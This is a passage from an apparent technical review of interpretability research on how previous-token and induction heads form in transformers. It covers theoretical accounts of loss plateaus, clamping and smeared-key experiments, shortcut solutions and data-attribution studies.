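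As far as attention measurements can show, the previous-token part and the matching rise together in Reddy's network. In the equations, $\alpha$ gets a gradient only after $\beta$ has started to grow, so the order at the very beginning is the same as in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues. But with only eight pairs, the two develop too close together for a clear lag. Reddy chose the equations to reproduce the network's behavior and did not derive them from its weights. Muşat and colleagues fill part of this gap by showing how gradient descent can lead to three corresponding numbers in their own task.

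The slow phase might also be unnecessary in some language models. Many use the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn the residual stream into logits, which Reddy suggests could give $\gamma$ a useful value from the start. Only the matching would then delay the previous-token link. Both accounts treat the circuit as three interacting parts, as does *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), which identifies three subcircuits by clamping activations during training.

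### When memorization takes over part of the task

In text, the model can often predict the second token of a familiar pair from its weights, without using the context. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* extends the symmetry argument of Muşat and colleagues to data that contain such pairs. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the key-query and output weights stay within a 28-dimensional space. Training moves the weights mainly along four directions in this space. Three of them form the induction circuit, and the fourth maps each token directly to its usual partner.

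The fourth direction grows first because it needs no attention. It then removes the error on every example it can solve, which leaves less for the induction circuit to learn from. Let $f_r$ be the share of tokens too rare to memorize and $f_v$ the share of common tokens whose next token differs from the usual one. In the limit of a large vocabulary and complete memorization, the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

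$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

If 10 percent of tokens are rare and 5 percent of the others have an unusual successor, this factor is 0.145, so training the circuit would take about seven times as long. The same factor applies to the previous-token link, the matching and the output, so memorization delays all three without changing their order. Repetition speeds up training, because the gradient on the circuit is about $b$ times as large if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context.

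### A plateau after the previous-token head has formed

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove that a similar plateau and sudden drop can occur even when the previous-token head is already complete. Their model has one head in the first layer and two in the second. Stage I of training changes only the first layer. Stage II keeps that layer fixed and trains both second-layer heads together.

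The tokens are random numbers, and the model must produce two outputs at the end of each sequence. The first is the token two places before the last. Wang and colleagues call this the four-gram part because it uses a fixed window of recent tokens. The second, the induction part, is an average of earlier tokens, each weighted by how well the token before it matches the last token. The four-gram part has $r$ times the weight of the induction part.

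In Stage I, the first layer has only one trainable number, $p$. The score for an earlier token at distance $d$ is $-p(d-1)$, so any positive $p$ favors the preceding token, and a larger $p$ strengthens this preference. Wang and colleagues prove that $p$ grows without limit, which eventually puts all attention on the preceding token. They give no time scale for this stage.

In Stage II, the model first reduces the four-gram loss by at least 99 percent in a time that doesn't grow with the sequence length $T$. During this period, the induction loss falls by no more than 1 percent. It then stays almost unchanged until a time of order

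$$\frac{(1+r)^2\, T \log(1/\sigma)}{w_\star^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the small value at which all the weights start and $w_\star$ is the strength of matching that the task requires. The induction loss has fallen by 99 percent after a time of the same order. Doubling the sequence length therefore roughly doubles the plateau, and so does reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001.

The logarithm appears because the matching score is a product of a query weight and a key weight, which stay equal throughout training. When both equal $w$, the score depends on $w^2$ and its gradient is proportional to $w$, so $w$ grows exponentially from $\sigma$. The four-gram head selects by position, and its score depends on a single number that can grow at a steady rate from the start. The factor $(1+r)^2T$ appears because the induction part contributes only a small share of the total loss, and that share shrinks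 as sequences get longer.

In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the previous-token part develops first because they train it first and use a position rule that favors lag 1. The four-gram part also makes the previous-token part useful before any matching exists, since one second-layer head can read the token that the first layer has copied forward. In the analysis by Muşat and colleagues, by contrast, the previous-token link is still growing during the plateau.

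### A phase transition in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain an abrupt change without following training over time. They ask which attention pattern is most probable once the model has seen $P$ training sequences. Their model has a single attention layer, and its task is simply to output the preceding token at every position of a sequence of $T$ random tokens. (For the first position, the target is the last token.)

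They begin with random weights, which make some attention patterns more likely than others before any training. Bayes' rule combines these initial probabilities with how well each pattern fits the data. After averaging over the weights, they reduce the possible patterns to a mixture of uniform and previous-token attention. In simplified form, the negative logarithm of a pattern's probability is proportional to

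$$\frac{\Delta^2}{g} - \frac{P}{\bar\sigma^2\, T}\,F(\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap between the preceding token and the others. The first term is the cost of an unlikely pattern, with $g$ setting how much the scores vary initially. In the second term, $F$ measures how well the pattern fits the targets, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the noise the model assumes in them. The most probable pattern has the lowest total.

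A small gap is penalized but does little to focus attention on the preceding token. In a sequence of 25 tokens, a gap of 1 gives that token only 10 percent of the attention, whereas a gap of 5 gives it 86 percent. Uniform and previous-token attention can therefore both be better than any pattern between them. As $P$ increases, the previous-token solution improves until it becomes more probable than the uniform one. The best pattern then jumps from uniform to previous-token attention, which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

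A useful gap has to be about $\log T$, so its penalty is of order $(\log T)^2$, while the benefit grows with $P/T$. The jump therefore occurs when $P$ is of order $T(\log T)^2$. In the main experiment, the loss fell abruptly at about 300 training sequences. The predicted attention patterns closely matched those of networks trained with the Adam optimizer and those of networks sampled from an approximation to the Bayesian distribution.

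When Lavie and colleagues replaced softmax with linear attention, the change was more gradual. The model began to attend to all positions equally, through a continuous transition, and then shifted smoothly toward the preceding token as the amount of data increased. The abruptness in this task therefore comes from softmax and, unlike the sudden drop in the models with three interacting parts, doesn't depend on several layers having to learn together.

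In this account, the previous-token head doesn't form before or after another part of the circuit, because the model has no second layer and is trained directly to output the preceding token. Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition happens without warning, but their claim compares models trained on different amounts of data. Within a single training run, the weights can still change gradually before the loss drops, as they do in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues. The calculation by Lavie and colleagues relies on very wide models and strong regularization, and they leave open whether adding a second layer would change the type of transition.

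## Experiments that freeze, fix or supply part of the circuit

If the parts of an induction circuit speed up each other's formation, a model that has one of them from the start should learn the rest sooner. Testing this requires an intervention during training, because removing heads from a finished model can show only that the model needs them, not how they formed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and nine from OLMo 1B. Accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell to zero, while removing matched random heads did not lower it. The drops were small, however, because the original accuracies were only 4 percent for Pythia and 1 percent for OLMo.

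Bietti and colleagues froze parts of the circuit in their untrained state during training. Other experiments instead supply a part in its finished state.

### A task with images and labels

Singh and colleagues trained a model on sequences that show two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeat one of the images. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model couldn't memorize which label belonged to which image. With 50 images and five labels, the training set contained 78,400 different sequences. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward networks, and the loss covered only the final answer.

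Accuracy first settled at about 50 percent, when the model gave roughly equal probability to the two labels in the sequence and had ruled out the other three. After this plateau, the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent, as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The trained model also handled new images and new pairs of labels.

A previous-token head has little direct use in this task. At the last position it attends to the second label, which is the correct answer half the time. Its output is mainly useful as input to the second layer's matching.

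### Many heads share the work

All eight second-layer heads came to behave somewhat like induction heads. The strongest, head 3, appeared first. The model reached about 98 percent accuracy with only head 3 active in that layer, and about the same with only head 3 removed. Singh and colleagues also trained models with only one second-layer head active. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full set.

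Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many heads developing gradually can together produce a sharp change. That explanation doesn't fit the single-head runs well. Their loss also dropped abruptly, so the cause must lie at least partly within one circuit.

In the first layer, heads 1, 2 and 5 attended to the previous token. To find out which induction heads they supported, Singh and colleagues kept one head active in each layer and left the second layer's values as they were in the intact model. First-layer head 1 supported second-layer head 3, first-layer head 2 supported second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3, and first-layer head 5 supported second-layer heads 1 and 3. The best pair, first-layer head 2 with second-layer head 3, reached 90 percent accuracy. Previous-token heads and induction heads therefore do not form fixed pairs, and the loss of one previous-token head may go unnoticed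 because another can replace it.

In a further test, Singh and colleagues removed groups of first-layer heads but kept either the second layer's attention or its values from the intact model, which showed what the rest of the first layer does.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with original second-layer attention | Accuracy with original second-layer values |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (1, 2 and 5) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
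| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Almost all of the previous-token heads' effect is on where the second layer attends. The other five heads affect what that layer copies, a role the standard diagram of the circuit omits.

Larger models also contain components with overlapping functions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* examined five-layer models on a task that requires two induction steps in a row. Besides the four components that the standard construction needs, one model had three helper components that raised accuracy. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads grew stronger when an intervention on the training data weakened others. A 14-million-parameter model showed no such compensation.

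### Clamping parts of the circuit throughout training

To test how the parts affect one another, Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the preceding token.
2. It copies that token into the residual stream.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the attended label to the output.

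They then held some of these steps in their finished state from the start of training by fixing activations, the values a model computes for each input, and trained the remaining weights. They call this method clamping.

Fixing weights is a simpler method, but its results are harder to interpret because they depend on the models' starting weights. When a new model received the first layer of a trained one, its second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights. Otherwise, the second layer had to learn to read information from unfamiliar directions in the residual stream. A working previous-token head is therefore of limited use until the next layer can read its output.

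The three-factor loss $\frac12(1-abc)^2$ illustrates the effect of clamping. When all three factors start at 0.1, their product reaches 0.857 at time 9.8. Holding $c$ at 1 shortens this to 3.2, but the curve still has a short plateau. Holding both $b$ and $c$ at 1 shortens it to 1.8. The remaining factor then follows $\dot a = 1-a$, so the loss falls fastest at the start and has no plateau. A plateau that remains after clamping therefore suggests that at least two interacting parts still have to be learned.

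Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to the circuit that uses second-layer head 3.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole first-layer contribution | Steps 3 to 5 | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
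| Copying to the output | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

Supplying previous-token attention did not remove the plateau. Most versions of this clamp fixed one or several heads and moved the drop only slightly earlier or later. Fixing all eight first-layer heads severely slowed learning. Singh and colleagues suspect that fixing all eight prevented some heads from helping with copying, which fits the ablation results above.

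Supplying the whole first-layer contribution had a much larger effect. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, this clamp calculated the second layer's attention as if its input were A A 0 B A, with each label replaced by the image before it. The second layer took its values from the original sequence. It still had to learn which directions to read, but it no longer had to separate the current token from the copied one within a single vector. The faster learning may therefore come partly from this cleaner input as well as from the previous-token information.

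Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: the first layer (steps 1 and 2), matching (step 4 and the reading of queries and keys), and copying (step 5 and the reading of values). The subcircuits correspond to the three numbers in the theories of joint training, including Reddy's nested logits. The clamping experiments gave the same division when repeated with five different initializations.

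#### Why testing checkpoints gives a different answer

Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one a perfect attention pattern, and measured how well it copied. Copying seemed to improve abruptly, but it improved smoothly when they supplied perfect attention throughout training.

In an ordinary run, the copying weights get only a weak signal until matching improves. Poor matching therefore delays their learning in the checkpoint test, and clamping removes this delay.

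An imperfect supplied part can still help, but its quality affects the result. Singh and colleagues fixed one second-layer head to split its attention between the correct and wrong labels. As they made the split more even, the smooth decline in loss slowed, and eventually the usual plateau and drop returned because the other heads had to learn the task. A weak, newly formed head would therefore help less than a perfect clamp does.

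### The slowest part depends on the data

No single subcircuit limited the speed of learning in all conditions. Singh and colleagues varied the numbers of image classes and labels, and measured matching and copying separately by supplying the rest of the circuit.

Adding image classes mainly slowed matching, and adding labels mainly slowed copying. Both changes delayed the drop in loss in an ordinary model, so its loss curve alone would not show whether slower matching or slower copying was responsible. The pattern appeared with most initializations, though in some cases an ordinary model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

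Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Their experiment varied only the number of labels in a small classification task, so this remains a prediction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* gives some indirect evidence that copying matters in Pythia models. Its method for finding training samples that promote induction heads worked less well when it considered only the heads' matching pattern and ignored their output.

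They did not report a comparable data experiment for the first layer alone. The clamps show that supplying the first layer speeds up learning, but not which properties of the data would make that layer the slowest part.

### Mixing each key with the previous one

The smeared-key experiment of Olsson and colleagues tests the role of previous-token information in models trained on text. They changed the key at position $j$ to

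$$\tilde k_j = m\,k_j + (1-m)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own mixing weight $m$ between 0 and 1. The first key is unchanged because it has no predecessor. Queries and values are also unchanged.

With this change, a head can match the token before a position without help from an earlier layer. Suppose its weights give a score of $\mu$ when the query and an ordinary key come from the same token, and zero otherwise. If B follows an earlier A, the query from a later A scores $(1-m)\mu$ at B and $m\mu$ at the earlier A, provided the earlier A is not the first token and does not follow another A. With $\mu = 10$ and $m = 0.1$, the scores are 9 and 1, so the head attends mostly to B. With $m = 0.5$, the two scores are equal. The model still has to learn a suitable mixture, the match between queries and keys, and what to copy.

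Olsson and colleagues otherwise trained these models like their ordinary small models, on about 10 billion tokens over 10,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. The one-layer models developed in-context learning, and the two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues show how much earlier in graphs but don't give a figure.

Barez and colleagues point out that this result is better evidence of how the ability forms than an ablation can be, because the intervention changes whether and when the ability develops. The smeared-key models had only one or two layers, so the result is little evidence of what the change would do in a 40-layer model. Barez and colleagues nevertheless describe the shift as occurring in deeper models generally. Olsson and colleagues write of "two-layer and larger models", but rate this evidence as weak for large models.

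Smeared keys made learning faster, whereas supplying previous-token attention in the clamping experiments hardly changed the timing. The two interventions supply different parts of the circuit. A head with fixed previous-token attention still needs value-output weights that copy the token, and the next layer still has to find the copy in the residual stream. Smeared keys put the token's information directly where the match takes place. Clamping the whole first-layer contribution is similar in this respect, and it also made learning faster.

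Smeared keys also separate the two uses of the previous token better than a supplied head would. They help a model match earlier patterns, but they leave the values unchanged, so they don't copy the preceding token's content to the output. If ordinary previous-token heads still formed early in models with smeared keys, a likely reason would be that these heads directly help predict common sequences.

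### Both heads appear during the same drop in loss

A small benchmark with no direct use for the previous token shows what happens when nothing is supplied. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, draw $T$ independent vectors of random numbers, $e_1$ to $e_T$, and choose one of them, $e_{t_0}$, as the hidden match. The final vector $e$ and the target $v$ are

$$e = C e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V^\star e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

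where $C$ and $W_V^\star$ are fixed matrices, and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The model has to find the earlier vector that correlates with the last one, and then output a transformed version of the vector after it. Since the vectors in the sequence are independent, copying the previous one helps only with the match.

In the main run, each sequence had eight 16-dimensional vectors before the final one, and the correlation with the match was about 0.69. The model was a two-layer version of the Llama 3 architecture with nine heads per layer. At step 120, before the loss dropped, no head had a clear role. As the loss dropped, previous-token scores rose sharply in first-layer heads and induction scores rose sharply in second-layer heads, and both were high by step 200.

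Gonon and colleagues found the same coincidence in models with 2 to 32 layers and sequences of up to 1,024 vectors, whenever the model solved the task. Harder tasks delayed the change and made it more gradual. One-layer models never solved the task, although some of their head scores rose.

These results show that a previous-token head with no direct use need not be visible long before the induction head. They don't establish that the two begin to develop at the same time. The scores for individual heads come from steps 120 and 200, so either type could have started developing first in the 80 steps between. The learning rate also increased until step 200, so the timing partly reflects the training schedule. Attention scores can miss early growth in the weights, as in the equations of Muşat and colleagues.

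The short sequences in the main run make a delay harder to see. Gonon and colleagues estimate that nearly uniform attention gives a previous-token score of about $H_T/T$, where $H_T = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1T$. For $T = 8$ this is 0.34, compared with 0.125 for the induction score on this task. The first layer therefore carries a fairly strong trace of the preceding vector from the start, so the second layer can begin to learn from it without a specialized head.

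#### Reusing or fixing the trained circuit

Gonon and colleagues also supplied a complete circuit. They trained a model on the random vectors, froze its internal layers, and trained only new input and output embeddings on the image-label task of Singh and colleagues. The model reached 90 percent accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch needed. The circuit can therefore work on quite different inputs. Because the experiment transferred all the internal layers together, it doesn't show how much of the reduction in computation came from the previous-token head.

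For their mathematical analysis, they instead fixed a perfect previous-token head and the correct value weights, and trained only the second layer's key-query matrix. This version of the task has no noise, so the final vector exactly equals its match. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the course of training, the matrix grows without limit, logarithmically with the number of steps. Its direction approaches the one that separates correct matches from wrong ones by the widest margin, and attention concentrates increasingly on the correct position. The result assumes that training reduces the loss to zero, and it does not explain the sharp drop in the full transformer.

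### Faster learning does not mean earlier formation

An experiment that supplies one part of the circuit can show that the rest forms more slowly without it, but not that the part forms first in ordinary training. For example, in the three-factor model, holding any one factor at 1 cuts the learning time by about two thirds, even though all three factors grow at exactly the same rate when none is held fixed.

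The equations of Muşat and colleagues give a more extreme example. The previous-token link $\alpha$ emerges last, but matching grows at a rate proportional to $e^\alpha$. Once the output is in place, holding $\alpha$ at 5 instead of 0 would make matching grow about 148 times faster at first. So the part that helps most when supplied early may be the one that ordinary training produces last.

Interventions on the training data have a similar limitation, because they can affect several parts of the circuit at once. *Patterning* (2026) changed the weight of selected training tokens, which could either speed up the formation of induction heads or almost prevent it.

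In the image-label and Gaussian tasks, as in the trigger task, the previous-token head has little direct use in prediction. The results show how the head interacts with the rest of the circuit, but they can't rule out that the head forms earlier in a language model for another purpose.

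## Experiments on data and initialization: which attention route wins

Most of the tasks discussed so far have one good solution, in which a previous-token head passes information to a second head that matches content. Other data allow several solutions. For instance, if a token always recurs after the same number of steps, a head can use position alone to find the token that followed its previous occurrence. The training data and the starting weights then determine which solution a model learns.

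### Two ways to find the same token

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) designed a task that a model can solve using either position or content. Each sequence contains $\ell_1$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger and its output, then $\ell_2$ more irrelevant tokens and the same trigger again. The model must then give the trigger's output. In the training data, $\ell_1 = \ell_2 = \ell$, but $\ell$ can differ between sequences.

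The second trigger is then at position $T = 2\ell + 3$, and the output is at position $\ell + 2$, which equals $(T+1)/2$. A model can match the trigger and copy the token after it, as an induction head does, or it can ignore the tokens and read the position halfway back. Both solutions give perfect accuracy in training, but they differ when the gaps are unequal. In this example, A is the trigger and B is its output.

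| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, gaps of 3 and 3 | F | G | H | A | B | J | K | L | A |
| Test, gaps of 1 and 5 | F | A | B | G | H | J | K | L | A |

Matching gives B in both rows. The halfway rule reads position 5 in both, so it gives B in training and H in the test.

The halfway rule differs from a constant lag. The output is $\ell + 1$ positions back from the second trigger, so a constant lag works only if every training sequence has the same gap. With several gaps, the model needs a separate link between positions for each sequence length.

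Kawata and colleagues analyze a model with one attention layer, in which each position's embedding already includes the identity of the previous token. Their analysis therefore shows which route a later head takes when previous-token information is available, but not whether a previous-token head would form.

### How varied distances weaken the shortcut

Kawata and colleagues start all weights at zero, then take one gradient step on the value-output weights, followed by one on the key-query weights. With a single trigger and a single gap, the second step creates two kinds of link, both with strength proportional to $1/T$. One leads from position $T$ to positions $\ell+2$ and $\ell+3$ (the embedding at $\ell+3$ also contains the output, as its preceding token). The other leads from the trigger to any position whose preceding token is the trigger.

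When gaps vary, each gap trains its own positional link, but all gaps train the same matching link. If a share $q_\ell$ of the sequences has gap $\ell$, the strongest positional link is proportional to the largest value of $q_\ell/T$, and the matching link is proportional to the sum of these values. Since $T$ grows roughly in proportion to $\ell$, Kawata and colleagues compare the two with what they call the max-sum ratio:

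$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

The ratio is 1 if all sequences have the same gap and falls as the gaps become more varied. It also falls when the gaps become longer, even if the width of their range doesn't change.

| Gaps in training, all equally common | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.41 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 13 to 18 | 0.20 |

Adding triggers weakens matching relative to position. Each trigger needs its own matching link, which is trained only on sequences containing that trigger, while the positional links are trained on every sequence. With $n$ equally common triggers, each matching link is $n$ times weaker.

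The theorem therefore puts the boundary at a ratio of order $1/n$. Below one threshold of this order, the trained model answers correctly for every pair of gaps that fits within the maximum length, but above another it fails on at least some sequences with unequal gaps. The result assumes unlimited data and far fewer triggers than vocabulary tokens. A second theorem gives thresholds of the same order for a large enough finite sample.

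Widening the range of gaps to get below the threshold can take a lot of compute. If the gaps start at 1, the width of the range has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers, but if the shortest gap is proportional to the number of triggers, a width proportional to that number is enough. Kawata and colleagues calculate the distribution that needs the least compute, assuming that compute per sequence grows with the square of the gap. It uses gaps from 1 to $n$, each with a probability proportional to its length, so $q_\ell/\ell$ is the same for every gap. For four triggers, the probabilities are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent.

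The effect of the number of triggers seems to contradict Bietti and colleagues, who found that the circuit developed faster with more triggers. In their task, more triggers give the model more predictions to learn from in each sequence. Here each sequence has only one trigger, so adding triggers spreads the same amount of evidence across more of them.

### Accuracy on unequal gaps

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model on 8,192 sequences, with gaps drawn evenly from ranges between 3 and 15. They tested it on sequences of lengths seen in training, but with the first trigger moved. Accuracy tended to rise as the range widened, and models with more triggers needed a wider range to succeed.

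The models made the kinds of errors that the theory predicts. Some gave the token halfway back, and others gave the token at the earliest output position in the training data, wherever the second trigger stood. Both errors became less common as the gaps became more varied. The weights showed the same trend. With two triggers and a single gap of 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the matching links, but with gaps from 3 to 8, the matching links were stronger.

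A more standard three-layer transformer, with all its weights trained together, showed the same trend but a less sharp transition. Its embeddings did not include the preceding token, so where it succeeded on unequal gaps, it must have learned to relate the output to the trigger before it. Accuracy alone can't show whether it used a previous-token head to do this.

These experiments use absolute position vectors, which let a model learn a different link for each position. With relative encoding, the halfway rule would be harder to represent because it needs a different lag for each gap. A constant gap would still allow a shortcut with a constant lag. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts models with relative encoding would learn.

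### Batch size, context size and the start of induction

Even if distances vary enough to rule out a positional shortcut, matching is useful only if the text repeats itself. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* examines how much repetition is needed and how the size of each training update affects when induction begins. For models trained on web text, it fits three straight line segments to the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training, and takes the first bend as the start of induction.

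For a batch of $B$ sequences, each with a context of $C$ tokens, the number of updates before this bend is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Induction forms after $UBC$ tokens, or $e^{13.26} B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates and 46 million tokens. Increasing the batch to 128 sequences reduces the updates to about 1,300 but raises the tokens to 170 million. With more tokens per update, induction therefore forms after fewer updates but more total tokens.

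The fit covers 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and its predictions correlate with the observed token counts at 0.986. The token counts varied little when the researchers repeated six configurations with two more random seeds.

Context size has a different effect here than in Zucchet and colleagues' task, where longer sequences prolong the wait because attention has more positions to distinguish. In natural text, a longer context also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. The paper suggests that these benefits outweigh the difficulty of distinguishing more positions. The unit of time also explains part of the difference, since even in the formula a longer context requires more tokens.

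To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers kept the batch and context sizes constant and selected text according to whether each 64-token chunk contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the induction score rise faster but had no significant effect on when the rise began. When only 30 percent of chunks contained a repeated pair, induction heads did not emerge. They also did not emerge with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, perhaps because text that short rarely contains repeated pairs.

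### How often repeats occur and how reliable they are

A second set of experiments separates two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, which gives an induction head an earlier occurrence to match. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all occurred earlier, so the frequency is 0.4. Only two of them, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

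The researchers generated sequences from the bigram statistics of web text and imposed a chosen frequency $P_A$ and reliability $P_B$ on the second half of each one. From 60 models, they estimated the boundary

$$P_B = 0.156\, P_A^{-0.378}$$

On this curve, the fitted prefix-matching score of the strongest head is 0.5. The required reliability is 0.16 when 90 percent of tokens are repeats and 0.89 when only 1 percent are. The boundary is approximate, since at a frequency of 0.1 induction heads formed in the model with a reliability of 0.3, below the 0.37 given by the formula.

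Reliability mattered more than frequency for forming induction heads. They formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, which made repeated pairs 9 percent of the data. Swapping the two values kept that percentage the same, but induction heads did not form. When reliability is low, copying the token that followed an earlier match would usually raise the wrong logit.

In a third set of experiments, the researchers built nine artificial bigram tables, some of which made the next token depend on the current one. The tables also varied in overall token frequencies and in whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors. When the next token did not depend on the current one, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures showed partial induction behavior in some of these models.

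Where tokens did depend on their neighbors, induction heads formed whenever repetition was frequent and reliable. Categories and token frequencies mattered only when repetition was near the threshold for forming these heads. With a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the data had both categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

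All these results concern induction heads. The experiments measure attention to the induction target, the head's contribution to the correct logit, and the model's success at recall. None of these measures shows when previous-token attention begins, and a model that falls short of the boundary might still contain previous-token heads that no later head uses.

The artificial data provide indirect evidence about previous-token heads. Apart from the imposed repetition, the next token depends at most on the current one, so the token at $t-1$ has little direct use, yet induction heads still formed. As in the trigger task, an induction circuit therefore seems able to develop without the previous-token head first being directly useful.

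### Which training samples promote each type of head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* examines both types of head in Pythia models. Its estimate of a training sample's influence on a head is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, $f$ measures how well the head performs its function, and both gradients are with respect to that head's weights. $H$ approximates the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Without $H$, the formula would give the overlap between the gradient step on the sample and the direction that raises $f$ fastest.

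For a previous-token head, $f$ is the average attention to the preceding position in random sequences, and the calculation includes only the key-query weights. For an induction head, $f$ is the head's direct contribution to the logits of the correct continuations, and the calculation also includes the value-output weights.

The researchers retrained four models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the period when the heads emerge. They removed or duplicated the most influential samples, up to 10 percent of the total. Removing them delayed or weakened both previous-token and induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form faster. The same changes to random samples had little effect. The scores eventually reached similar levels in all versions, so these samples affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed.

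This is direct evidence that the content of training data affects previous-token heads. It is weaker evidence about how previous-token and induction heads depend on each other, because the influence formula covers only a sample's direct effect on the chosen head. The researchers note that a sample can also act indirectly through an earlier head. A change in an induction head after retraining could therefore come partly from a change in the previous-token head that feeds into it.

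The samples that most promoted induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, code, database records and meaningless repeated strings. The top 10 percent of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Samples that promoted one induction head usually promoted the others too, but had much less effect on other types of heads.

Adding artificial samples with the same repetitive structure also raised induction scores, by 10 to 16 percent in the four models. The researchers used a language model to describe the patterns in influential samples and write programs that generated similar ones. For the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from its own influential samples raised the score by 2.6 percent, while patterns from the smallest model's samples raised it by 9.8 percent.

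#### Steady accumulation and a sudden rise

The replacement and masking tests described earlier covered steps 1,400 to 1,500. Influential samples from as early as step 1,000 and as late as step 2,000 still promoted induction heads in that window. The heads also kept developing when the researchers masked 95 percent of the window's samples.

They conclude that induction heads develop as useful evidence accumulates steadily throughout training. In their account, the score rises once enough evidence has accumulated, which happens sooner with repetitive samples. This fits the theories of joint training, in which the weights grow gradually and their combined effect appears late.

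The masking result is weaker evidence than it seems from the percentage alone. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so about 50 sequences remain at each step after masking. Under the batch-size formula, a batch 20 times smaller needs only about three times as many updates. A slower but continued rise would not be surprising, then, even if some periods of training mattered more than others.

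Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show that a sample's influence can change sharply during training. They studied a two-layer linear network that learned to distinguish animals from plants before it learned to distinguish mammals from birds. The example "dog" at first helped the network learn about "sparrow" and later hindered it. Briefly removing a sample had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked. They also report that, in language models, the influence of tokens in induction patterns changes suddenly at known developmental transitions.

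These findings are compatible with the replacement test, because that test changed which samples the model received within one window, not when it received them. The same kinds of sample could remain useful between steps 1,000 and 2,000 while their effect on the model rose and fell. The replacement and masking tests also measured only induction heads, so they do not show whether previous-token heads develop by steady accumulation.

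### Three possible circuits in a three-layer model

The starting weights can affect which head becomes the previous-token head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* examines this in a three-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer, trained on in-context bigrams. Any two of the three heads can form an induction circuit, in which the earlier head attends to the previous token and the later head matches content.

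Let $\beta_{12}$ measure how strongly the second layer matches what the first has copied, and $\beta_{23}$ how strongly the third matches what the second has copied. The researchers varied the starting values of both and recorded which circuit the model learned.

| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting values that favored the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Large $\beta_{12}$ and large $\beta_{23}$ |
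| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Large $\beta_{12}$ |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Large $\beta_{23}$ |

Whether a circuit wins can depend on the initial size of weights it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from $\beta_{12}$, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a large $\beta_{23}$ as well as its own $\beta_{12}$. The circuit in layers 2 and 3, which uses $\beta_{23}$, fits the simpler prediction that the circuit whose own weights start largest wins.

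The researchers suggest that the circuits interact during training. The two that begin in layer 1 both need that layer to attend to the previous token, so progress on one can help the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. It needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs layer 2 to match content. It also needs layer 3 to match what layer 2 has copied, while the circuit in layers 1 and 3 needs layer 3 to match what layer 1 has copied.

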